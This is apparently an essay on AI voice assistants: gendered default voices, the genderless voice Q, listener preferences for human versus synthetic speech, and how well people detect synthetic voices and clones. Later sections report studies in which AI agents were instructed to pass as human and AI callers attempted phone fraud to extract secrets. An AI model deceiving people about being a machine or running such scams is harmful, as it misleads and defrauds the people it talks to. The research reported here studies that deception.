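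Ian Bogost, a writer for The Atlantic, thought that giving assistants firmer replies to insults could not help much. He described Alexa as software that Amazon had made a woman and then a servant, and wanted companies to reconsider giving machines a gender at all. He is right that a firmer reply to an insult doesn't change the other commands people give the assistant. But the old replies did separate harm if they taught anyone that women find insults flattering, and companies could remove them without persuading customers to accept a different voice.

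In 2026 Amazon gave users of Alexa+, its newer AI assistant, a choice of four personality styles: Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. The Sweet style acts as the user's "biggest cheerleader", while the Sassy one uses sarcasm and censored swearing. Amazon says users can combine any style with any of eight voices, so the Sweet style can have a man's voice. This separates what the assistant says from the voice it uses, as critics wanted, but it also lets users who want a devoted female assistant choose one.

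### Ending the female default

Apple removed Siri's default voice in iOS 14.5, released in April 2021 (Apple, 2021). People now choose a voice when they set up a device, and the update added two English voices. The change also applied in countries where the default had been male, according to TechRadar's *iOS 14.5 gets rid of Siri's default voice*.

Google had tried a different method, assigning each user a voice at random and naming the voices after colours instead of calling them male or female. The two methods can have very different results. Suppose that 60 of 100 users prefer a female voice and 40 a male one, but only one in ten of those who get the wrong voice changes it. With a female default, 4 people switch and 96 end up with a female voice. If everyone has to choose, 60 end up with one. If the company assigns voices at random, with half the users getting each, 51 end up with a female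 voice after some switch.

Requiring users to choose a voice therefore respects what they want, while assigning one at random does more to weaken the association between women and assistants. Anyone who accepts Lai's point about repetition has a reason to prefer random assignment. However, it would leave 45 of the 100 users with a voice they didn't want, and most of them would never learn how easily they could change it.

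Alexa was the last major assistant to get a male voice, iClarified reports. Amazon labelled it "new" and the female one "original", and let users call the assistant Ziggy instead of Alexa. By changing both the name and the voice, users could remove almost every sign that the assistant had been female, but they had to make the changes themselves.

In 2026 the female default survives on some of the main assistants.

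- **Siri** still leaves the choice to its users. MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026) counted seven American and four British voices. Owners of the newest devices can also make these voices more expressive or, as Engadget's *How to change Siri's voice* puts it, "more robotic and neutral".
- **Alexa+** starts with a voice that appears in its settings as "Feminine 1, upbeat", according to Rossman (2026), in *I just want to hear the old Alexa*. Users can switch to three other feminine voices or four masculine ones.
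- **Google** varies by product. Its search app and AI Mode start with Cosmo, which Make Tech Easier describes as feminine. For Gemini on home speakers, Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* tells users how to pick a voice but doesn't name a default.
- **ChatGPT** has people choose a voice the first time they use it in the desktop app, according to OpenAI's *Using voice*. OpenAI describes its nine main voices by temperament, such as "composed and direct", without mentioning gender.

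The labels companies give assistants' voices have changed more than the default voices. In 2017 Samsung described the female voice of its assistant Bixby as "chipper" and "cheerful" and the male one as "assertive" and "confident", then withdrew the descriptions. Amazon's current labels don't follow that pattern and describe its masculine voices as friendly, warm, smooth and calm.

Google avoided calling its assistant voices "male" or "female" by describing their pitch instead. According to 9to5Google's *Here are the new Google Assistant Gemini voices on Nest Mini*, Google named the voices after plants and called Fern "higher" and Verbena "deeper" when it tested Gemini on its speakers. It has since removed such descriptions from the Gemini app, according to Li's *New Gemini Live voices rolling out, Android widget gets Neural Expressive icons*. Even without a gender label, most users will probably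 hear Fern as a woman.

### Can a voice have no gender?

In March 2019 Copenhagen Pride and the advertising agency Virtue released Q, which they called the world's first genderless voice for AI. They had a production budget of $3,000 and couldn't build an assistant, so they hoped the public would press Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to offer Q alongside male and female voices.

The makers of Q, a voice designed to sound genderless, began with pitch. By their account in Love the Work (2019), men's voices lie between 80 and 140 Hz and women's between 175 and 220 Hz, so they aimed for 145 to 175 Hz. The final voice was at about 153 Hz, according to FOX 29's *Meet Q, the first genderless voice assistant*.

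Changing the pitch wasn't enough, because listeners also hear sharper "s" sounds and longer vowels as female. A voice at 153 Hz with long vowels might just sound like a woman with a deep voice, so a sound designer altered the "s" sounds and vowels too.

The team tested versions of the voice in three rounds, on about 4,600 people in all. Dezeen's *Q is the world's first gender-neutral voice technology* reports that participants rated the voices from 1 (male) to 5 (female), and that the team kept adjusting the voice until people heard it as neutral. But an average of 3 doesn't necessarily mean that listeners agreed, since a voice would also average 3 if half of them rated it 1 and half rated it 5.

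In *Project Q*, Julie Carpenter, the project's research adviser, reports that half of the respondents couldn't tell the gender of Q, a voice its makers called genderless. The rest split evenly between male and female. Q is therefore gender-ambiguous, since listeners didn't agree, but half of them still heard a gender.

The result may not apply to the general public either. According to Carpenter, the respondents defined themselves as nonbinary. They may therefore be more willing than most people to leave a voice unclassified as male or female. Dezeen describes the survey only as Europe-wide.

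Naim Zirau and colleagues found less ambiguity in a 2021 study in which people booked a flight or took a financial survey with the help of voices at different pitches. Participants consistently assigned a gender to the neutral voice, even though they could answer that they were undecided, according to *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* (Blakemore, 2024). Q may have been a better-made voice, but its makers chose it because it was ambiguous, so their survey probably overstated its ambiguity.

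Telling users that an assistant has no gender doesn't seem to help much. When Brookings asked in 2020, all four assistants denied being women, and Siri compared itself to cacti. Rossman still calls Alexa "she" throughout a 2026 column. It may be easier to avoid gender by making an assistant less human-like. AliGenie, Alibaba's assistant, spoke in a cartoonish voice that was not obviously male or female, and a deliberately robotic voice might work too. Kai, a text-only banking chatbot, tells people who ask its sex that it is a bot.

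Apple now offers a gender-neutral Siri voice, recorded by a member of the LGBTQ+ community, though Blakemore notes that it isn't the default. Neither Amazon nor OpenAI currently lists Q among its voices.

Q's makers also had two conflicting aims. They wanted a voice that belonged to no gender, but Carpenter also saw it as a way to represent nonbinary people, whom existing assistants left out. If Noble is right that an obedient female voice teaches children to give women orders, then an obedient voice that children associate with nonbinary people would teach them to give nonbinary people orders. Noble's argument therefore supports a voice that nobody identifies with, but such a voice couldn't represent nonbinary people.

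### What users prefer

Companies usually defend female voices by saying that customers like them. A Microsoft spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal in 2017 that for a "helpful, supportive, trustworthy assistant", "a female voice was the stronger choice". Amazon said its research had found women's voices more sympathetic and pleasant. Blakemore cites a 2020 survey in which most men and most women wanted a female voice on their smart speaker.

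West and colleagues reply that the research is mixed. Some studies they cite found that people prefer low, masculine voices, while others found that people prefer voices of the opposite sex. Another found that listeners like a male voice for authoritative statements and a female voice for help. Apple gave Siri a male voice in Britain and France, so it can't have believed that listeners everywhere prefer female voices.

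Listeners' preferences can reflect prejudice. According to West and colleagues, BMW recalled a navigation system in Germany in the late 1990s because many drivers complained about taking directions from a woman. Few people would think such complaints a good reason for a company to hire only male guides. Choosing a male voice for software wrongs no particular woman, because a software voice isn't a job applicant, but the example shows that customer satisfaction alone can't settle which voice to use.

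A majority preference for female voices would justify offering them, but not making them the default. In the example of 100 users, all 60 who wanted a female voice got one when everyone had to choose. With a female default, another 36 people who preferred a male voice also got a female one because they never changed the setting. A company could object that each extra question makes setup more tedious, but Apple already asks users to choose a voice.

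Survey answers may also reflect habit. When Amazon replaced Alexa's familiar voice with the perkier "Feminine 1", most of the people Rossman spoke to wanted the old one back. Both voices are female, so gender doesn't explain their preference. After a decade of female defaults, some of the preference for female assistants may come from the same attachment to the familiar. West and colleagues compare it to the objections of airline passengers when airlines first let men work as flight attendants.

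### Sky and the film *Her*

A dispute in 2024 showed how much a company could want one particular female voice. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his AI assistant, voiced by Scarlett Johansson. In September 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Johansson to voice ChatGPT, but she declined. By her account in the Anchorage Daily News (2024), he thought her voice would help people "feel comfortable" with AI.

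OpenAI launched five other voices that month, including a female one called Sky. On 10 May 2024 Altman asked Johansson to reconsider. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the company presented a more conversational version of ChatGPT three days later, and that Altman posted the single word "her". Johansson said Sky sounded "eerily similar" to her and that she was shocked and angry.

OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) says that another actress voiced Sky and that the company cast her before it approached Johansson. OpenAI still withdrew the voice on 19 May out of respect for Johansson, and it is not among ChatGPT's current voices.

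Johansson objected to the use of her likeness without her consent, which would be just as serious if she were a man. But Altman's reported reason for wanting her supports the critics of gendered voices. He wanted to reassure people about an unfamiliar technology, and he chose a voice that audiences knew as an affectionate woman who was always available, although the assistant in the film eventually leaves the man. OpenAI also looked for a "warm, engaging" voice that inspires trust, but it applied the same criteria to all five voices.

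### Reflecting stereotypes or creating them

Another defence is that assistants only reflect stereotypes that people already hold. Chris Mayhorn, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, told Blakemore that people apply social norms almost automatically when they hear a voice. In a study he worked on, participants trusted a female voice more for advice about medication and saw female voices as more benevolent. Brookings notes that Stanford researchers found in the 1990s, long before Siri, that people applied gender stereotypes to computer voices. On this view, changing an assistant's voice won't end the association between women and help.

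That history is right, but a product that reflects a stereotype can also strengthen it. Television didn't invent the female secretary, but viewers who see only female secretaries may find it harder to imagine a male one. Assistants with female voices could have a stronger effect than television, because users practise giving the orders themselves, or a weaker one, because users know they are talking to a machine.

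Some remedies need stronger evidence of harm than others. Asking people to pick a voice takes a few seconds and leaves every voice available, so even a modest risk of harm justifies it. The same risk justifies stopping assistants from thanking people for insults. Removing male and female voices would take away something many users enjoy, so companies would need much better evidence of harm before doing that.

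## Do listeners still prefer human voices?

Companies defend lifelike voices much as they defend female ones, by saying that customers like them. On average, listeners still prefer human voices to synthetic ones. But in a careful test from November 2026, people were about as willing to talk to one company's synthetic voices as to human actors, even though they thought the actors sounded more human. Earlier studies could hardly have found this, because their synthetic voices usually sounded both less human and less pleasant than the recordings of people.

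### Ratings from 2018 to 2022

In the German study from 2018, Baird and colleagues found that listeners liked a voice more the more human it sounded. Newer synthesis methods came much closer to human speech than older ones, and the researchers linked the older voices' low ratings to pitch that varied too little. Flat pitch makes a voice sound both less human and duller, and the study can't show which of the two listeners disliked.

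*The Human Takes It All* (Kühne, Fischer and Zhou, 2020) compared three female voices in an online survey of 95 adults, seven of whom were excluded for extreme ratings. The voices came from Sophia, a humanoid robot that has appeared on television, IBM's Watson software, and a human speaker. Each voice read five short passages from interviews with Sophia, including praise for Britain and a plan to take over the world by charm. One listener complained, "It didn't sound like the voice truly loved British architecture." Listeners rated the human highest on every quality except eeriness, where she scored lowest.

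Kühne and colleagues also report that listeners liked a voice more when it was more human-like, but this finding is narrow. Participants rated how human the voice sounded and, separately, how human the character behind it seemed. Of these two ratings, only the character rating predicted how much they liked the voice, and only for Sophia. For both synthetic voices, the main predictors of liking were how pleasant and how trustworthy the voice seemed. The calculation held pleasantness constant, so it would not show whether people like human-sounding voices because they are more pleasant.

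It also compared different listeners' ratings of the same voice. Suppose Anna gives the robot Sophia 5 out of 7 for both human-likeness and likeability, while Ben hears the same clips and gives 2 for both. The two ratings rise together even though the voice hasn't changed. Anna may just be more generous, and more agreeable participants did rate Sophia's voice as more natural and likeable. To find out whether people like a voice more when it sounds more human, researchers have to vary how human it sounds.

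For *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022) had 165 people in a laboratory in Linz, Austria, each listen to one of five female-sounding voices. All five gave the same German talk, just over two minutes long, about the history and technology of robots. The researchers told everyone that the speaker was a robot. One voice was a recording of a trained human speaker with the breaths edited out. Two were ordinary synthetic voices, Amazon's Vicki and Microsoft's older Hedda. The other two were altered versions of Vicki, one with a metallic echo and one with its pitch raised to sound like a cartoon character. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 to 5, by the 163 people whose answers the researchers kept.

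| Voice | Human-likeness | Pleasantness | Eeriness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speaker | 3.85 | 4.06 | 2.14 |
| Vicki | 2.19 | 3.15 | 2.41 |
| Hedda | 1.99 | 2.64 | 2.82 |
| Vicki with raised pitch | 1.65 | 1.90 | 3.32 |
| Vicki with metallic echo | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3.45 |

Participants generally found more human voices more pleasant and less eerie. They also named the robot, and were more likely to choose a human name such as Julia over one like T380 if its voice was realistic.

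Schneier and Raghavan propose putting every AI voice through a ring modulator. The echo that made Vicki sound metallic lowered the voice's pleasantness by about a point and raised its eeriness by about as much. A ring modulator is a different effect, and a mild setting might do less harm, but listeners will probably like a voice less if it sounds metallic.

For each of six fields, Schreibelmayr and Mara then asked people how far they would agree with using the robot they had heard. Averaged over all five voices, acceptance was highest for information and navigation (4.07 out of 5), followed by business and finance (3.46), entertainment (3.10), customer service (2.84), care (1.98) and companionship (1.68). Acceptance rose with human-likeness in every field. The correlation was strongest in care but still only 0.39, so a more human voice may not be enough to overcome people's objections to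 a robot carer.

Companies also ran surveys, and some had an interest in the answer. In Voicebot's *What Consumers Want in Voice App Design* (2019), 240 panellists rated human voices 3.86 out of 5 on average and synthetic ones 2.25. Voicebot, a publisher of voice technology news and research, ran the survey with Pulse Labs, which sells tests of voice products, and Voices.com, a marketplace for hiring voice actors. Voices.com benefits if companies conclude that they need human voices. The main comparison used only two human and two synthetic voices. Panellists often called the male human voice "enthusiastic" and the synthetic voices "monotonous", so they may have preferred the livelier delivery rather than human voices as such.

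Voicebot reports that human voices were rated 71.6% higher, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. If panellists had given the same answers on a scale from 0 to 4, the human voices would have scored 129% higher.

### Comparisons with newer voices

By the end of 2022, companies were selling synthetic voices that could sound happy, sad or angry. *Attractive synthetic voices* (Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri, 2025) tested whether people found them as appealing as human ones. In the study, 75 people in the United States listened online to four human and four synthetic voices, each saying "Kids are talking by the door" in four emotional tones. Listeners rated how attractive each voice was and how much they would like to interact with the person, on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers didn't mention AI until after these ratings.

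Listeners gave the human voices an average of 4.28 for attractiveness and 4.10 for willingness to interact, compared with 3.45 and 3.49 for the synthetic voices. Yet they often took the synthetic voices for human when the researchers later asked them to sort the clips. A voice that can pass as human may therefore still be less attractive than a human one, although the lower average could come mainly from listeners who recognized the voices as synthetic.

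Listeners also preferred voices that they heard as happy and gave lower ratings to those they heard as sad or angry, whether the voice was human or synthetic. So a designer can make a voice more appealing by making it sound happier, without making it sound more human.

Listeners disagreed widely about which voices were attractive, which the averages don't show. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement with each other on attractiveness was 0.18. When they heard some of the clips again, their agreement with their own earlier ratings was 0.71, so individual tastes were stable even though they varied from person to person. That is a reason to let users choose a voice, though it doesn't help a receptionist who has to listen to a voice somebody else chose.

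Bruder and colleagues generated their synthetic voices in December 2022, so their results don't cover the best current voices. *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (Iribe and Kumar, 2025) describes the start-up Sesame's test of its own newer model. Eighty paid listeners compared human recordings with the model's versions of the same lines, judging about 15 pairs each. When they heard the lines without context and chose which felt more like human speech, they had no clear preference. When they also had the previous 90 seconds of the conversation and chose the more appropriate continuation, they consistently favoured the human recordings.

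This makes sense, because a line can sound human and still be wrong for the occasion. A cheerful "I'm sure it'll be fine" might sound human on its own, but it would be jarring after someone has described a worrying test result. However, Sesame changed both the context and the question, so to find out how much the context mattered, it would also have had to ask listeners who knew the conversation which version sounded more human.

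Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, kept the context the same and changed only the question they asked listeners. They took 120 replies that actors had improvised as customer-service staff and had six commercial text-to-speech systems speak the same words. Listeners heard what the caller had just said and then two versions of the reply, all through a simulated phone line. One group chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and the other chose the agent they would prefer to talk to. The researchers didn't tell either group which agents were human.

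In the comparison with the actors, 199 listeners picked the synthetic voice as the more human one in 19% of trials, though they preferred to talk to it in 36%. The actors still won on both questions, but listeners preferred the most popular system, made by Cartesia, in 49% of trials, which is practically a tie.

Another 455 people compared the systems with each other. Voices from the company Rime had a 68% chance of beating an average system on human-likeness, but only a 49% chance on preference. Google's voices had a 33% chance on human-likeness and also 49% on preference. A company that chose Rime for sounding so human would therefore get a voice that callers liked no more than Google's.

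The way the voices spoke explains part of this. On both questions, listeners favoured faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses, but livelier pitch helped only on the question of which voice they wanted to talk to. Girard and colleagues point out that a bored employee may sound more human than an enthusiastic one, even if customers don't prefer the bored one.

They also tested eight voices from each system and found that voices from the same system differed from each other about three-quarters as much as the systems did. This weakens the earlier studies, which often used one voice to represent a whole company or method. Schreibelmayr and Mara's participants may have preferred Vicki to Hedda because of those two particular voices, not because Amazon's technology sounded more human than Microsoft's.

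The systems in this test read out transcripts without hearing the caller. Speech-to-speech models such as GPT-Live might do better, since they can hear whether a customer is upset. They might also do worse, because they have to come up with their own replies, while the systems tested here read the actors' words. Girard and colleagues work for Fluid Concepts Research, whose licensed collection of role-played calls supplied the recordings.

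Two companies reported compatible results in July 2026. Askable Labs, which collects conversational data with AI, found that emotion and tone predicted listeners' preferences better than how human a voice sounded, according to MediaPost's *AI Robotic Voices Shut Down Humans* (2026). A robotic sound was still the most common complaint. Hume, which sells evaluations of voice models, published a benchmark on Hugging Face based on 785,000 ratings of text-to-speech. No system ranked in the top five for all eight groups of abilities. A voice that reads account numbers reliably may be poor at expressing sympathy, so a bank and a companion app could reasonably choose different voices.

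### Is there an uncanny valley for voices?

The rating studies have so far found no uncanny valley for ordinary synthetic voices, although few have tested voices human enough to show one. They don't support the confident statement in *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) that researchers now accept that the uncanny valley applies to voices as well as robots, so that small irregularities in a nearly human voice can cause discomfort or distrust.

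In a study by Kühne and colleagues, participants who thought Sophia or Watson sounded more human found the speaker less eerie, the opposite of the uncanny valley the researchers had expected. Differences in human-likeness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in eeriness. In the Linz study, too, the most human voice was the least eerie.

But no voice in the Linz study was rated close to the level of human-likeness where the valley should be. In Mori's original graph, liking peaks at about 70% human-likeness and is lowest at about 85%. The human speaker's rating of 3.85 is 71% of the way from 1 to 5, and Vicki, the next most human voice, is 30% of the way. Schreibelmayr and Mara acknowledge this problem and suggest that participants may have rated the human speaker as less human because her breaths were missing, or because they had just heard that she was a robot.

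Ross, Corley and Lai (2024) ran into the same difficulty in *Is there an uncanny valley for speech?* Listeners rated altered versions of a synthetic voice modelled on a single speaker. Approval tended to rise with human-likeness, perhaps levelling off slightly, but every version averaged below 50% for human-likeness, so the researchers drew no conclusion about an uncanny valley.

Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Deviation from typical organic voices best explains a vocal uncanny valley*, found an uncanny valley after adding kinds of voices that most earlier studies had left out. Fifty psychology students in Cardiff rated healthy speakers, people with voice disorders such as vocal fold paralysis, digitally distorted recordings, and synthetic voices and sounds. The researchers found no valley when they looked only at the healthy and synthetic voices, but one appeared when they included the disordered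 and distorted voices. Students found the voices of real people with voice disorders eerier than the synthetic ones.

Listeners can therefore find an unusual human voice eerie, but in this experiment the dip came from illness and distortion, not from speech synthesis. By Diel and Lewis's own account, the synthetic voices in their graph lay before the valley, so their conclusion that synthetic voices escape it goes too far. These voices included Microsoft Sam, a well-known robotic voice, and more modern ones from IBM and Google. A more lifelike synthetic voice might still be eerie if a fault made it sound as if it came from a damaged throat.

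They also tested a popular explanation of the uncanny valley, that people feel uneasy when they can't decide whether something is human. Students sorted the voices into humanlike and not humanlike as quickly as they could. Neither the time they took nor how much they disagreed predicted how eerie a voice was. If that also holds for the newest voices, a waiter who isn't sure whether a caller is human won't necessarily find the voice eerie.

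The customer-service test provides some indirect evidence about current voices. Rime and Cartesia were almost tied as the most human-sounding systems, but people most wanted to talk to Cartesia, while Rime was average on that measure. If listeners disliked Rime's voices because they were almost human, they should have disliked Cartesia's too. Girard and colleagues didn't ask about eeriness, though, so some listeners may have found both systems unsettling.

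### What a good rating leaves open

Most listeners in the older studies heard a sentence or two and never had to answer, so those studies don't establish that a company should always use the most human voice it can get. Romportl (2014) had 30 volunteers hold conversations with two synthetic voices, one more natural than the other, in a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, where a hidden person plays part of the machine's role. About three-quarters preferred the more natural voice, according to Kühne and colleagues. Romportl thought that people's enthusiasm for new technology could probably outweigh any uncanny effect. That may be less true now that the technology is familiar.

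A machine also has more chances to disappoint listeners in a long conversation. Roger Moore argued that a human-like voice leads people to overestimate what a device understands, and Schreibelmayr and Mara warn that lifelike voices may raise expectations that the machine can't meet over time. Someone who gives a warm voice 5 out of 5 after two minutes may find its warmth irritating after a week of misunderstood requests.

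What a voice says matters too. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2026) reports that the content of German speech didn't affect how human it sounded to people who knew no German, and that these people rated synthetic voices as more human-like than native speakers did. Similarly, Kühne and colleagues found that non-native speakers of English gave higher ratings than native speakers on everything but eeriness. Because 75 of their 95 participants were non-native speakers, an all-native sample might have liked Sophia and Watson even less. If content does affect people who understand it, their opinion of a voice talking about children by a door may not predict their opinion of the same voice refusing their insurance claim.

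Another problem is that the old synthetic voices differed from human ones in quality as well as in human-likeness. The cartoon version of Vicki was shrill, and the metallic one had an echo. Ross and colleagues provide better evidence that quality and human-likeness can vary separately. Their listeners rated voices with reduced pitch variation about twice as high for pleasantness and friendliness as for human-likeness. This is somewhat encouraging for people who want assistants to sound artificial, since it suggests that a voice can be recognisably artificial and still reasonably pleasant. A designer would probably do better to start with a clear synthetic voice and leave it a little plain than to add a metallic effect to a lifelike one.

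People don't necessarily trust the voices that sound most human either. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 British listeners rated 40 human voices and 40 voices invented by software from the company ElevenLabs. On scales from 0 to 100, the invented voices sounded less real (44.7 against 64.0) but slightly more trustworthy (57.9 against 53.8) and much more dominant (58.1 against 40.4). A second group of 50 heard clones of the same human speakers. The clones sounded about as real as the originals, and the difference in trustworthiness was too small to be statistically reliable.

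This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a slightly artificial sound will put people on their guard. Listeners in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment also found the machine-like voice less trustworthy but showed no clear sign of following its advice less. Lavan and colleagues' ratings, however, are first impressions of unfamiliar voices reading sentences about rainbows. They collected them before telling listeners that some voices were AI-generated, so the ratings don't show how far people trust a voice that they know is a machine's. Someone might also think that a voice sounds trustworthy and still refuse to give it their card number.

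People can also like a human voice without wanting it to mislead them. The participants in Linz preferred the human voice even though the researchers had told them it was a robot's. A few didn't believe this, which may have raised the ratings a little, but the result suggests that a company can tell listeners they are hearing a machine and keep much of the appeal of a lifelike voice. Bruder and colleagues, by contrast, asked listeners how much they would like to interact with "this person", so those who rated a synthetic voice highly may have thought it belonged to a real person they would like to interact with.

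Schreibelmayr and Mara think ethics may still require people to be able to tell that a voice is a machine's, even if they like how it sounds. They propose an experiment in which people hear a lifelike voice and learn only afterwards that it was a machine, to see whether they feel uneasy or less in control. Dave Strauss, the London restaurateur who told a realistic booking bot never to call again, had a similar experience.

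## Can people tell by ear, and what happens when they cannot?

People who hear a short recording can tell a synthetic voice from a human one somewhat better than chance, but not reliably. They also mistake many real people for machines. Machines have been easier to identify in live conversation, partly because they answer slowly or speak too evenly.

### Tests with recordings

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played 529 people real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin. Listeners spotted 73% of the synthetic recordings, with no difference between the languages, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. But the synthetic speech imitated just one speaker in each language and wasn't made with the best commercial software.

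Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans. They asked 300 people to judge 40 clips each, half of them real. The clips lasted about five seconds on average. Listeners recognised 60.8% of the clones as AI and 67.4% of the real voices as real. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions.

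Cloned voices pass as human more easily than voices invented by software. When Lavan and colleagues mixed invented voices with human recordings, listeners labelled 41% of the invented voices and 81% of the real ones as human. When they mixed clones with the same recordings, listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference small enough to be chance. On average, clones did not pass as human more often than real voices did, although some AI-generated faces pass as human more often than real faces.

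The share of human recordings that listeners judged to be human fell from 81% to 62% when they heard the same recordings alongside good clones. Lavan and colleagues had also cut the breaths and hesitations out of every clip, which removed some of the evidence that a speaker was human.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 people heard the openings of scam calls, read by two Americans or by two commercial AI voices, with the "um"s in the same places. They correctly judged whether the voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The exact figure means little with so few listeners and only two human speakers, but the result shows how badly people can do when an AI voice hesitates like a person.

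People are better at telling whether a voice is human when they can compare two voices directly. In the customer-service test by Girard and colleagues, listeners usually picked the actor as the more human one. A receptionist who answers the phone has no second voice for comparison and isn't expecting a test.

### Hits and false alarms

A listener who called every voice a machine would catch every machine, so the share of machines a listener catches, called the hit rate, means little on its own. Researchers compare it with the false-alarm rate, the share of real people the listener mistakes for machines. In the test with 220 cloned speakers, the hit rate was 60.8% and the false-alarm rate was 32.6%.

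If a receptionist answered 100 calls, 20 of them from machines, and judged voices as well as those listeners did, she would recognize 12 of the machines and mistake 26 of the 80 people for machines.

| Caller | She thinks it is a machine | She thinks it is a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Person | 26 | 54 | 80 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

She suspects 38 callers, but fewer than a third of them are machines. If she hung up on all 38, she would cut off more than two people for every machine. She judges 66 calls correctly, while a colleague who assumed that every caller was human would judge 80 correctly. Her suspicions would be wrong more often if machines were rarer. If only 2 of the 100 callers were machines, she would probably catch one and wrongly suspect about 32 people.

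The listener can catch more machines by becoming more suspicious, but she will also suspect more people. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such judgments, assumes that each voice sounds more or less artificial to her and that she says "machine" above a certain level. Some people sound more artificial than some machines, so if she lowers that level, she will suspect more of both. By the usual formula, to catch 16 machines instead of 12, she would have to suspect about 44 people instead of 26.

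Listeners can also be too cautious about calling speech artificial. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 Americans to listen to recordings with some background noise and mark any passage that sounded artificial. They marked 3.6% of the authentic speech and only 8.3% of the speech in wholly synthetic recordings. These figures understate how well they did, since someone who distrusted a whole clip because of one odd word might mark only that word.

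Erscoi and Kinnunen warned some of the listeners that a malicious group was targeting the platform, but the warning made no clear difference to how well they detected synthetic speech. Listeners rated the synthetic recordings lower for quality, so some may have heard that something was off without concluding that the speaker was a machine.

Other evidence suggests that people have become more suspicious in recent years. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems, and compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in 2021, but recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the faults in synthetic speech but have come to distrust real speech.

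Greater suspicion probably explains only part of the drop. If players had only become more suspicious, they would also have caught more fakes, about 80% by the same formula, so the fakes must have become harder to recognise too. Müller and Choong's breakdown supports this, since players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, against 75.4% of those from an older type of system. Some of the real recordings also came from collections published after 2021, so part of the drop may be due to the recordings rather than the listeners.

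Practice doesn't help much. The game told players the right answer after each clip, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, though weaker players may have given up sooner. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but didn't make the listeners better at identifying them.

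### Live conversation

People on the phone can judge a caller by more than the sound of the voice. They can notice how long the caller takes to answer and ask unexpected questions.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine speech-to-speech systems available in 2025, including GPT-4o, and had 397 others judge whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the machines to be human in 7% to 31% of cases, compared with 87% for human speakers in English and 70% in Chinese. The researchers had evened out the pauses, so slow answers can't explain the gap. The machines followed the conversation almost as well as people did, but their rhythm was too regular and they lacked hesitations and breaths.

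Clones passed as human about as often as people did, which seems to contradict this result, but those listeners heard only a single sentence read aloud. Listeners can mistake a voice for human after one sentence and still recognize it as artificial over half a minute of talk, when a person would have laughed or changed pace.

People who talk to a machine themselves also report noticing quickly. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people on video calls with AI agents instructed to pass as human, and did not tell the participants that they were talking to AI. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised this within ten seconds, and only 1% said they never had. However, many had noticed the agent's odd movements or facial expressions, which nobody can see on the phone. The agents also took 3.8 seconds on average to answer, about 15 times as long as people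 take in face-to-face conversation.

Such reports are also unreliable because people make them in hindsight. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) had 240 volunteers play a company secretary and take three phone calls each, all from AI callers. One of the three callers attempted vishing, which is fraud by phone, by trying to get a secret from the volunteer. After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of the volunteers said they had noticed at once or after a few exchanges. Before that, only 30% had described anything about the caller's voice or manner as unusual. Some may have recognised a machine without thinking it strange, but others probably overestimated how quickly they had noticed.

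None of these experiments used GPT-Live or Dessa. Volunteers in the phone experiment complained that the AI paused too long and interrupted them, and one wished it would say "mhmm" while it listened. The new models do say it, and Block advertises that Dessa answers without an awkward wait. People will probably find it harder to tell an AI from a human by ear on the phone in 2027 than they did in 2024.

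For now, a machine passes as human most easily when it says little. A call to book a table takes half a minute, and listeners can't question a voicemail or a recorded message.

### Passing as a person and passing as your son

A generic human-sounding voice makes listeners think a person is calling, and a voice clone can also make them think they know who it is. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes the second as the newer problem, because synthetic speech "may pass as the speech of a particular person".

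Voice clones often pass for the person they copy. In a second experiment by Barrington and colleagues, 304 people heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking, without being told that any of the voices might be synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes only 11% of the time. The voices belonged to strangers, though, and a mother might be better at recognizing a clone of her own son's voice.

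The difference matters because people rely on the two beliefs in different ways. A waiter doesn't care whose voice is booking a table so long as somebody turns up. A mother sends bail money only because she thinks her son is asking for it. A fraudster who clones a voice also wrongs the person imitated, by using up in one call the trust that person may have spent years earning. But cloning isn't always dishonest, since people who are losing their speech can use a clone to keep their own voice.

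### Loss of choice and false sales talk

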